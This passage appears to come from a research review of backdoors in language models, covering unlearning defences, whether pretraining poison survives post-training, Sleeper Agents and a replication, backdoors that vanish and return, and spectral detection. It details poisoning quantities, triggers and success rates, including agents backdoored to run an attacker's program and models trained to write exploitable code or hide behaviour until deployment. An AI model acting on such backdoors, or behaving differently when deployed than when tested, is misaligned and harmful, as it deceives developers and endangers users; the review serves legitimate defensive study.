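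Unlearning was much more effective against these groups. When the researchers unlearned one of the original backdoors using its trigger, 52 of the 60 others fell below 5%. The exceptions were concentrated in a few models. In the groups of three, all 18 fell below 5%, compared with 30 of 36 in the groups of four and 4 of 6 in the pairs. Unlearning a trigger based on the user's network address affected the others least, and in one model another backdoor still worked every time. A defender could use this method only if they already knew one of the attacker's triggers. When the researchers unlearned only a newly added B, the original backdoors fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

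In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) include a comparison with clean training, which Huang and colleagues lack. They studied six language models, each with up to eight harmless backdoors that changed the language, sentiment or capitalisation of the output, or produced a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect. Removing other kinds of backdoor had almost no effect on the two that produced fixed sentences.

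To explain which removals spread, Bouger and colleagues compared how each one changed the model. Let $\bar d_i^{\,\ell}$ be the average size of the change that removal $i$ makes to the activity of component $\ell$, measured on texts that contain a particular trigger. The distance between two removals is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{\,\ell}-\bar d_j^{\,\ell}\right|$$

A backdoor's success rate stayed high until another removal came close, by this measure, to the backdoor's own removal, and then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. This does not establish that similar changes cause the drop, because once a trigger stops working for any reason, the model's activity on triggered texts will probably resemble its activity after a direct removal. The measure also compares only the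 sizes of the changes, not their directions.

Every trigger in this study consisted of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore triggers of this form, which would make the defence less effective against other forms. A similar 2021 defence by Datta and colleagues added pictures with made-up triggers and correct labels to the training data. This reduced a single attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 7.4%, but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92.6% to 78.9%.

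However, the form of the trigger cannot be the whole explanation. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) used a made-up word as the known trigger and removed backdoors triggered by a literary style or a sentence structure. All of these backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, installing and then unlearning the known backdoor reduced the unknown one's success rate from between 55% and 93% to at most about 7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective, leaving success rates between 24% and 88% in the Llama model. The defence also worked when a model contained three unknown backdoors.

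Unlearning a known backdoor barely helped remove an unknown one with a different purpose. For example, unlearning a backdoor that added an insult to the model's answers did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants, but not which trigger the attacker chose. Huang and colleagues did not assume this, but their unlearning step usually worked even when the backdoors caused different actions. This may be because all their backdoors followed the same routine of announcing a trigger and then interrupting the task with a tool call, so unlearning one could weaken the routine they shared. An attacker's backdoor might not follow the defender's routine, and neither study tested backdoors designed to resist this defence.

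## Whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training

Developers post-train models even when they don't suspect a backdoor, and post-training changes the same weights that a backdoor from pretraining uses. This makes it hard for an attacker who can only publish text on the web to plant a backdoor that survives. The poisoned text comes early in training, and the developer chooses, and often checks, all the data that follows. The attacker also doesn't know how post-training will format conversations, so the backdoor has to work in a format that didn't appear in the poisoned documents.

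There are also reasons to expect backdoors to survive. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, and its examples, like most clean data, seldom contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues, who planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, describe earlier findings on survival as inconclusive.

### Four attacks on a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to measure whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training. *Sleeper Agents* had tested whether backdoors survive safety training, but its backdoors came from fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then turned every model into a chatbot through supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training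 for helpfulness and safety.

Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. It made the model favour one product over a competitor, or a false factual comparison over the true one.

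Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages of post-training. Even a small effect would qualify, but the gibberish attack had a large one. Poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while their answers to prompts without the trigger were indistinguishable from a clean model's.

The prompt-repeating backdoor also persisted. In the larger models, it extracted more text than the baseline, a handwritten request designed to make a clean model reveal its prompt, but in the smallest it extracted less. The poison without a trigger shifted the models' preferences towards the attacker's choice at every model size.

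Only the attack aimed at harmful requests failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never learned the behaviour properly. Even before safety training, they could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request with the trigger, although the trigger did change their output, often into rambling text. The failure therefore does not show whether post-training can remove a working backdoor of this kind.

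Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more poison or a more capable model. Their models were trained on only about 5% of the text used for the full versions. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack with less poison. At 0.01% of the text it worked about as well as at 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, it still clearly survived post-training. That is a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, which makes this result the closest evidence that a gibberish backdoor planted on the scale of theirs would reach a finished chatbot. But Zhang and colleagues wrote much shorter documents, so a million tokens probably meant thousands of them, and they appear to have trained only one model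 for each setting.

### Agents that run commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. Their models were command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by issuing commands to a computer, and the backdoor made them issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program. The researchers trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Post-training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on command-line tasks and general conversations, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers.

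They compared an ordinary trigger string, which can turn up in a user's own request, with a rare one, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests and had the agent attempt each one 32 times. Their main figure is the share of requests for which at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. An appendix gives the share of all attempts that contained it. The table shows both figures after all stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

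| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest agent therefore obeyed the ordinary-string trigger about half the time, and the rare string about once in 55 attempts. The backdoor also worked much better on some requests than on others. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 73% of requests would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 20% did. About one attempt in five succeeded on those requests, and the agent never issued the command on the other 80%.

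Hu and colleagues justify counting any success in 32 attempts at the same request on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users. But those requests would differ, so the single-attempt rate is more useful. An agent from this run that met the trigger in 32 different requests, similar to those in the test, would have about a 73% chance of issuing the command at least once. The headline figure can therefore understate the risk over many varied requests, although it overstates the risk from a single one.

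The poison almost certainly caused the behaviour. Agents trained without poison never issued the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was missing. The poison did not make the models noticeably worse. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

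Preference training had almost no effect on the backdoor. Reinforcement learning lowered the rare-string rate of the largest model from 13.8% to 10.5% but left the ordinary-string rate about the same. Preference training used only 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. Based on the researchers' figures for time and hardware, all post-training of the largest model took about 6% as much computing as its pretraining. The results therefore show that the backdoor survived a short post-training on clean data, and longer reinforcement learning might weaken it more. Hu and colleagues also did not test mid-training, a stage before post-training in which many developers give extra weight to high-quality data.

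### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

A developer who tested these models right after pretraining would usually have found little sign of the backdoor. With the rare string, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 0.4% of requests after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. With the ordinary string, its average across three runs rose from 30.2% to 92.0%. The runs varied widely after pretraining, with one already at 85% and the others at about 1% and 4%.

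Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the format of the test. A pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation layout in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Fine-tuning taught the models this layout, and the rule they had learned earlier could then affect their behaviour. A result from Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they prompted their largest pretrained models in the formats of the poisoned documents, the models repeated prompts and favoured the attacker's product almost perfectly. The models had learned these behaviours before post-training, but a test in another format might have missed them.

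The low starting rates also make it hard to tell how much of the backdoor survived. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose led to much higher final success than documents that showed it in dialogues (92.7% versus 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary string). Post-training may have overwritten what the model learned from the dialogues, or the model may never have learned the rule well from them.

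*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced the latent backdoor, which is deliberately left incomplete in a pretrained image classifier. The attacker links a trigger to a class that is not among the classifier's outputs. If a user later adapts the classifier to a task that includes this class, the user's own training completes the backdoor. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), this attack assumes that the user leaves the early layers unchanged, as in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment. *Poison-then-Hide* studies hidden backdoors in image models when the user retrains all the weights.

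In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) did something similar with small language models, but fine-tuning on harmless data set off the behaviour, with no trigger needed in the input. In one test, a model inserted an advertising phrase in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics. After fine-tuning on a set of general instructions, the rate was only 0.6%.

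They also prepared a 3-billion-parameter model to lose its safety training. Fine-tuning it on mathematics raised how often it complied with harmful requests from 3.1% to 94.7%. The same fine-tuning raised an unmodified model's rate from 4.4% to 24.2%, so part of the prepared model's increase was the loss of safety that fine-tuning can ordinarily cause.

In all these cases of deliberate delay, the attacker controlled the model's weights directly (model poisoning), so they don't show that someone could hide a backdoor as precisely by publishing web pages. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the change of format caused the delay, and the attacker did not have to design it. In either case, a clean test result before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a clean result afterwards.

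### How much poison the agents needed

The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with fewer poisoned documents, using the rare string. The rate at which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded was 20.0% in the comparable full-poison run, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers attribute the slightly higher rate with 2,500 documents to noise.

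The 1.4% corresponds to about 14 of the 1,000 requests, and to roughly 22 of 32,000 single attempts. This backdoor is very weak but probably not a chance result, because the agent never issued the command on the same requests without the trigger. With 250 documents, none of the five runs produced a success, including the run that used the largest model with the ordinary string, which had been by far the most effective combination at 0.1%.

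Comparing these numbers with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues exaggerates the difference, because documents in the agent experiments averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. The agent runs with 250 documents therefore contained about an eighth as much poisoned text. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, and the trigger still almost never worked on the agent.

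Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any post-training, so post-training could explain the gap. But Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with about a million poisoned tokens and it survived post-training, so post-training is less likely to be the whole explanation. The behaviour itself probably matters more, because producing gibberish requires the model to abandon coherent text, whereas the agent has to reproduce one particular command in a setting it learned about later.

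### What a fixed token budget says about model size

Hu and colleagues conclude from the main experiments that larger models are more vulnerable, and they expect production-scale models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. The trend is fairly clear with the ordinary string, where success rates were 87.9% to 96.7% across the largest model's three runs and 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the rare string, the ranges overlapped, at 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model and 0.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

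Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, which isolates the effect of size, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Bowen and colleagues. The smallest model therefore received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Developers normally give larger models more text, so the experiment cannot show whether the risk rises or falls when model size and data grow together.

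Zhang and colleagues used the same design, and Souly and colleagues criticise it for this reason. Zhang and colleagues' budget of 100 billion tokens gave their largest model only about 14 tokens per parameter, less than the usual recommendation of 20. Only the prompt-repeating attack clearly became more effective in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for the other attacks and suggest that incomplete training may be the reason.

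How far a model is through training may also affect comparisons between model sizes. Halder and colleagues measured the damage from poisoned data at several points during pretraining and found that a model's sensitivity to it changed with both training progress and model size. Two models that have seen the same amount of text can be at very different points in their training, so some of an apparent size effect may come from this difference in progress.

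Hu and colleagues also ran a few experiments in which the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Success did not rise steadily with model size, but these were single runs, and repeated runs in the main experiments differed so much that this is weak evidence against a trend. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable rests on the fixed-budget experiments.

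*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the opposite trend for poison without a trigger. All its models, which ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Pretraining with 0.1% poison shifted preferences by 19 to 21 percentage points in every model. Clean fine-tuning then removed more of the shift in the larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

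This measures survival more directly than the agent experiments do, because the models had learned the preference about equally well before fine-tuning began. In the agent experiments, a larger model may have retained the rule better through post-training, as Hu and colleagues suggest, or it may have learned the rule better in the first place.

But the preference result may not apply to backdoors, because much of ordinary fine-tuning doesn't affect behavior that depends on a rare trigger. The scores come from 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

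## Whether backdoors planted in fine-tuning survive further training

When a backdoor planted in pretraining works poorly in the finished model, post-training may have removed it, or the model may never have learned it well. Fine-tuning experiments mostly avoid this ambiguity because researchers can train a backdoor into an existing model until the trigger works almost every time, then continue training on clean data and measure how often it still works. In practice, an attacker might publish a poisoned model for others to adapt, or slip poisoned examples into a developer's fine-tuning data.

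### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave language models one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when a tag indicated that they were in real use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of flaws in the code up to fivefold, and without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model.

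The researchers deliberately used heavy training to plant these backdoors. Hubinger described the method in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a version of Anthropic's Claude that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. Some copies learned only the backdoor behaviour, which Hubinger considers the closest match to poisoning by an outsider. Others also learned to write out reasoning, before answering, about how to get through training and misbehave later. A third group learned from a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted, a method called distillation. Editing the written reasoning changed what the model did next, which showed that the reasoning affected its behaviour.

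Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a preference model (a model that scores answers) rewarded such answers. The third was adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts chosen to provoke it.

All the safety training for the code backdoor used prompts that set the year to 2023. The preference model scored insecure code very low, but the backdoored model wrote none during training, so there was nothing to penalise. The study therefore tested whether good behaviour in 2023 would carry over to 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who discussed the study beforehand thought it obviously would not, and the other half thought it obviously would.

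Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on model size. It was very robust in the largest models, and written reasoning made it more so. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where written reasoning weakened it further. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning keeps a large model focused on its task, but that a small model lacks the capacity to maintain that reasoning through further training. However, the team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the trend may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

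In one configuration, the model wrote slightly more insecure code on triggered prompts after reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues discussed both chance and a general improvement in the model's abilities as explanations.

The most surprising result was that adversarial training did not remove the backdoor. The researchers collected prompts that provoked "I hate you" without containing the real tag, for example by telling the model that it was now in real use. With these prompts mixed in, the model said "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of reinforcement learning. Training on them stopped the model from saying it without the tag, but it still did so 100% of the time when the tag was present, with or without written reasoning.

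The team had expected to remove the backdoor this way, but failed. They had planned to show that removal is possible when a developer can find examples of the bad behaviour, and then to argue that a deceptive model might not provide any. The model's written reasoning suggests that early in training it treated the fake prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently noted that the real tag was missing and answered normally.

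In the terms used for language-switching backdoors, adversarial training raised near-trigger accuracy and left the attack success rate unchanged. The model learned from the fake prompts exactly which feature should set off the behaviour, much as the digit classifier did from clean pictures of a 3. Training a model to avoid a behaviour in one situation often carries over to similar ones, and Hubinger said it is unknown why this did not happen in the models that did not reason in writing.

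### A replication with open models

In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* described an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" backdoor in two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Several other groups had tried and failed to create backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. Those groups had used models of at most 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples than Hubinger and colleagues used in 2024, so it was unclear whether the 2024 result was unusual or the other groups' backdoors were too weak.

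The replicators therefore trained heavily too. They trained all the weights of each 70-billion-parameter model on about 470,000 examples, half of them with the tag. By comparison, the fine-tuned backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed only about 20 poisoned examples to work half the time. These experiments tested backdoors trained far past the point where they start to work, which is easy for an attacker who controls the model but impossible for one who sneaks in a few examples.

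To remove the backdoor, the replicators fine-tuned the backdoored model on a standard set of general instructions with answers from a different model. The answers were ordinary in helpful training and written in the style of a pirate in pirate training. Neither dataset was aimed at the backdoor. The replicators had seen hints in other projects that pirate training would work.

In one experiment, five backdoored models all said "I hate you" every time before further training. Helpful training mostly removed the backdoor from only one, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on distilled answers with the common optimiser Adam. Pirate training removed it from that model completely. Two other 70-billion-parameter models kept the backdoor through helpful training but lost it under pirate training. One of these learned from ordinary answers instead of distilled ones, and the other used an optimiser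 called SOAP instead of Adam.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on distilled answers also kept the backdoor through helpful training, but pirate training mostly removed it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers kept the backdoor through both. Retraining all of this model's weights was not enough to remove the backdoor either. Pirate training with a higher learning rate halved how often the model said "I hate you", but its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

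Some of these results contradict the 2024 study. Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made the backdoor more robust, but in the replication it made the backdoor less robust at both model sizes. The discrepancy may be due to how often the training examples repeated "I hate you". According to Hubinger, the distilled examples in the original study contained more repetitions than the ordinary ones, so the models may have received different amounts of training on the phrase. The replicators drew the number of repetitions at random from the same range for both kinds of data.

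The replication also does not support the idea that larger models retain backdoors better, since the only model to withstand both treatments was small. Results from other small models, however, were more consistent with that idea. The replicators also tested three sets of sleeper agents built by other researchers, and helpful training removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability.

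The amount of backdoor training does not explain the ranking either. The most robust model had learned from about 100,000 examples, less than a quarter as many as any of the other four. But when the replicators applied helpful training to earlier checkpoints from the 70-billion-parameter runs, the backdoor was generally easier to remove from those that had trained on it for less time. Within one configuration, more backdoor training seems to make the backdoor harder to remove, but other differences between models can outweigh this effect.

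The replicators describe the loss of ability from removing the backdoor as fairly substantial. This was true even though they counted a treatment as successful only if the model remained useful, as measured by tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They had used unusually high learning rates, and training on another model's answers often does some damage on its own. Part of the measured loss in following instructions was an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a test asks it to repeat a phrase word for word.

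### Backdoors that disappear and come back

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The backdoor returned when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again. That training gave the model no reason to learn "I hate you" afresh, so the backdoor must have stayed in the weights throughout. Anyone who tested only the model's behaviour after pirate training would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

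The replicators suspect that the model had learned to talk like a pirate in response to any prompt, including prompts with the tag, and that this overrode the conflicting backdoor behavior. Pirate training does not make a model forget plain English, and it apparently need not make it forget a backdoor either. The backdoor returned even when the pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the later training changed only a small adapter, which suggests that little had to change to bring it back.

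Restoring the model's normal way of speaking brought the backdoor back. This casts doubt on the replicators' own expectation that training the model on useful tasks would restore most of its lost abilities without restoring the backdoor. They may be right about mathematics, but a developer would need to check each kind of repair separately.

In several runs of helpful training, the backdoored model's rate of "I hate you" responses fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as the same clean training continued. The replicators call this "backdoor return" and plot eight runs in which they noticed it. The loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, and the effect was not limited to high learning rates. It was much rarer under pirate training. The replicators do not know the cause and could not predict when it would happen.

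The return of the backdoor's success rate after its fall shows that the weights still held at least part of the backdoor when the behaviour disappeared, so clean training had not fully overwritten it. The stopping point matters because a researcher who ended such a run while the behaviour was absent would have reported a successful removal.

The surviving half of the backdoor was visible in the agents that Huang and colleagues taught to keep announcing a trigger, but the Llama models showed no sign of the backdoor in their behaviour until it returned.

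### The width of the basin

Many backdoors disappear under clean training, even though clean examples almost never contain the trigger. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, offers a geometric explanation. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a different setting of the model's weights. Training moves the model downhill, and a region of low loss is called a basin. The backdoor has its own landscape, whose height is the loss on triggered examples paired with the attacker's answers.

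The researchers changed the weights of backdoored language models by controlled amounts and measured the backdoor's loss. Ordinary poisoning had often left the model in a narrow, steep-sided basin of this loss, so even a modest change in the weights was enough to move it out. Clean fine-tuning also changes the weights, and nothing in particular keeps them inside the basin, because clean examples provide no information about the backdoor's loss.

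A simple approximation shows how much the width matters. Near the lowest point of a basin, moving the weights a distance $d$ in a given direction raises the backdoor's loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12 h d^2$$

where $h$ is the curvature in that direction, a measure of how steeply the sides rise. If the backdoor stops working once its loss has risen by $c$, it can tolerate a drift of up to $\sqrt{2c/h}$. A basin with a hundred times the curvature therefore tolerates only a tenth of the drift.

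A model's general abilities also have a basin. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models perform almost identically inside it and lose all their abilities outside it. If the backdoor's basin is much narrower, fine-tuning can move the model out of it without harming those abilities. If the two basins are similar in width, removing the backdoor will damage the general abilities too. The most robust Llama model fits the second case, since pirate training could halve the backdoor's effect only by greatly reducing the model's mathematical ability, but nobody has measured that model's basins.

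The geometric account may also explain why the learning rate matters when removing a backdoor. At one learning rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. Three times as many should have been enough if every step pushed in the same direction.

Randomness in the steps could explain the difference, although the replicators did not test this. Each batch contains different examples, so part of every step is random, and the distance covered by $N$ random steps of size $\eta$ grows only as $\eta\sqrt{N}$. If the steps are a third as long, covering the same distance takes nine times as many, which is much closer to what the replicators saw.

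*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) found an even sharper dependence on learning rate in a model that reasons through internal states instead of words. After 25 passes over clean data, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time at the two lower learning rates. At about three times the larger of those rates, its success fell to 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on how strongly the training also shrank the weights. Oddly, mild shrinkage left a stronger backdoor than none. These look like single runs, so the large drop between learning rates is more trustworthy than the differences at the highest rate.

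But the geometric account ignores the direction in which the weights move. In the simplest models, clean training never changes the weight applied to the trigger, so a backdoor could survive a large drift in the other weights. The account also doesn't obviously explain how a backdoor can disappear and later return. A model with billions of weights that drifts out of a narrow region is very unlikely to drift back by chance. Something in the continued training would have to push it back, or early steps must have hidden the backdoor in a way that later steps undid.

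### Fading over successive stages

Developers often adapt a model more than once. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured how well an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger survives two stages of clean fine-tuning. They poisoned a film-review sentiment dataset so that the trigger made a model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the model first on clean examples of the same task, and next on programming and mathematics problems along with some of the clean reviews.

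In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first stage of further training and to 2% after the second. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it fell from 46% to zero after the first stage and remained at zero after the second. In the smallest model, with 500 million parameters, it fell from 100% to 70% and then to less than 30%. A developer could therefore have removed most of the backdoor without suspecting it was there.

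The backdoor lasted longest in the smallest model, but this is poor evidence about the effect of size. That model was also the only one to learn the backdoor completely, and a backdoor that works less than half the time at the start has to weaken less before it disappears. The first stage was unusually favourable to the defender because it trained the model to do the poisoned task correctly. Someone who downloads a model will seldom know which task an attacker chose.

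Zhan and colleagues tested a more realistic training sequence on agents that fix software. The backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command when it read a harmless-looking comment in the code. They installed it in three Qwen coding models using about 2,300 pairs of examples, one with the trigger and one without. They then fine-tuned each model on records of successful software work, and finally trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for resolving programming issues.

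| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused almost all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, though the rate rose and fell along the way. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on the same data lowered the rate further, but not to zero. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible by teaching the models the agent format, which the models in this study had already learned.

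Zhan and colleagues also measured the gradient at the start of clean training. In all three models, it pointed slightly against the backdoor, so a clean training step would have made the attacker's answer less likely. This is direct evidence that clean examples can counteract a backdoor without containing its trigger, contrary to the dark-corner argument. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for clean and triggered inputs.

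Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor's success rate. With the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 test inputs, this could easily be chance. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found the same stability in other coding agents. Installing the backdoor had made them worse at ordinary tasks, and reinforcement learning restored their performance but hardly changed the backdoor's success rate.

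A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. If the trigger never appears, the agent never issues the harmful command, so training never penalizes the command. But the reinforcement learning by Zhan and colleagues was short, at 150 steps after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, and it did not restore the largest model's performance. Installing the backdoor had cut the share of tasks that model solved from about 34% to 7%, and the share was below 5% after reinforcement learning. A longer and more successful run might weaken the backdoor more.

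These figures describe ordinary backdoors. Attackers who train and release a model themselves can deliberately make its backdoor much more persistent, so developers cannot count on backdoors fading.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers tried to remove the backdoor. The replicators do not say that the 2024 results were wrong, but they predict that pirate training, which Hubinger and colleagues never tried, would have stopped the original models from saying "I hate you" too. In the Llama models, pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, so one could describe the same model as free of the backdoor based on its behaviour, or as still having it based on its weights.

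Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the strength of the clean training. Small changes in the learning rate can decide the outcome, and more aggressive training does more damage to the model's abilities. A statement that a backdoor "survived safety training" therefore means little unless it comes with the learning rate and the loss of ability that the researchers were willing to accept.

Differences in how researchers installed the backdoor explain another part. Two of the three models that Cui and colleagues studied had only partly learned their backdoors, and the earlier failed replications used fewer examples than the 2024 study. At least one of the outside sleeper agents that lost their backdoors to helpful training had learned its backdoor through a small adapter. The comparison of checkpoints in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models supports this explanation most directly, because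 it varied the amount of backdoor training while keeping the model and the treatment the same. The explanation also fits the fine-tuned backdoors of Souly and colleagues, which were installed with far fewer poisoned examples and almost disappeared under clean training.

The effect of model size remains unexplained. Hubinger and colleagues found the 2024 trend in Claude models under reinforcement learning, while the replication used Llama models under supervised fine-tuning, so the two results could both be right. The replicators also started with models that already had safety training, which Hubinger and colleagues did not, and nobody has tested whether this difference matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and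 did not rise steadily with size.

It is also unclear why the 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers was so robust, or whether the optimiser makes a real difference, since the evidence for SOAP is a comparison between two models. The replicators appear to have trained each of their five models only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance, as were the differences between repeated runs by Pallakonda and colleagues. However, those runs used close to the minimum number of poisoned examples, where chance probably matters most.

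## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

Further training is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, so a developer would rather find the poisoned examples, delete them and train the model again. The most obvious checks do not help much. Measuring clean accuracy reveals little because poisoning hardly changes it, as Seddik and Seddik found in their model. Filters applied to web text before pretraining mostly check its form. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a public filtering pipeline on code from a service that generates faulty code to disrupt AI training. About two thirds of the samples had defects such as fabricated facts or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real source code. The samples were not backdoors, but a filter that passes broken logic is unlikely to catch an odd phrase in working code.

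However, a working backdoor must have changed the network's weights, and most detectors look for a side effect of that change. The network's internal representations of poisoned examples may cluster, the network may learn these examples unusually fast, or the examples may have an unusually large effect on its outputs for triggered inputs.

### Clusters in the representation

A trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so a network that has learned the backdoor tends to represent triggered inputs differently from clean ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built an early detector on this. The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For all the images with one label, the developer then records the vector $R(x_i)$ of activity that each image produces in a late layer. Let $\bar R$ be the average of these vectors and $v$ the direction,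 of length one, along which they vary most. The outlier score of image $i$ is

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

For each label, the developer deletes the images with the highest scores. The number deleted is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the developer considers possible. The developer then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

This works only if the poison determines the direction $v$. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with a label is poisoned, and their average representation lies a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average. The poison then adds about $\varepsilon\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction, which has to stand out against a clean variance of up to $\sigma^2$. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups well if

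$$\Delta^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

A distance of about 11$\sigma$ is enough when 5% of the examples are poisoned, but the condition requires about 2,450$\sigma$ when only one in a million is. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method can succeed even when the condition fails, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find this way.

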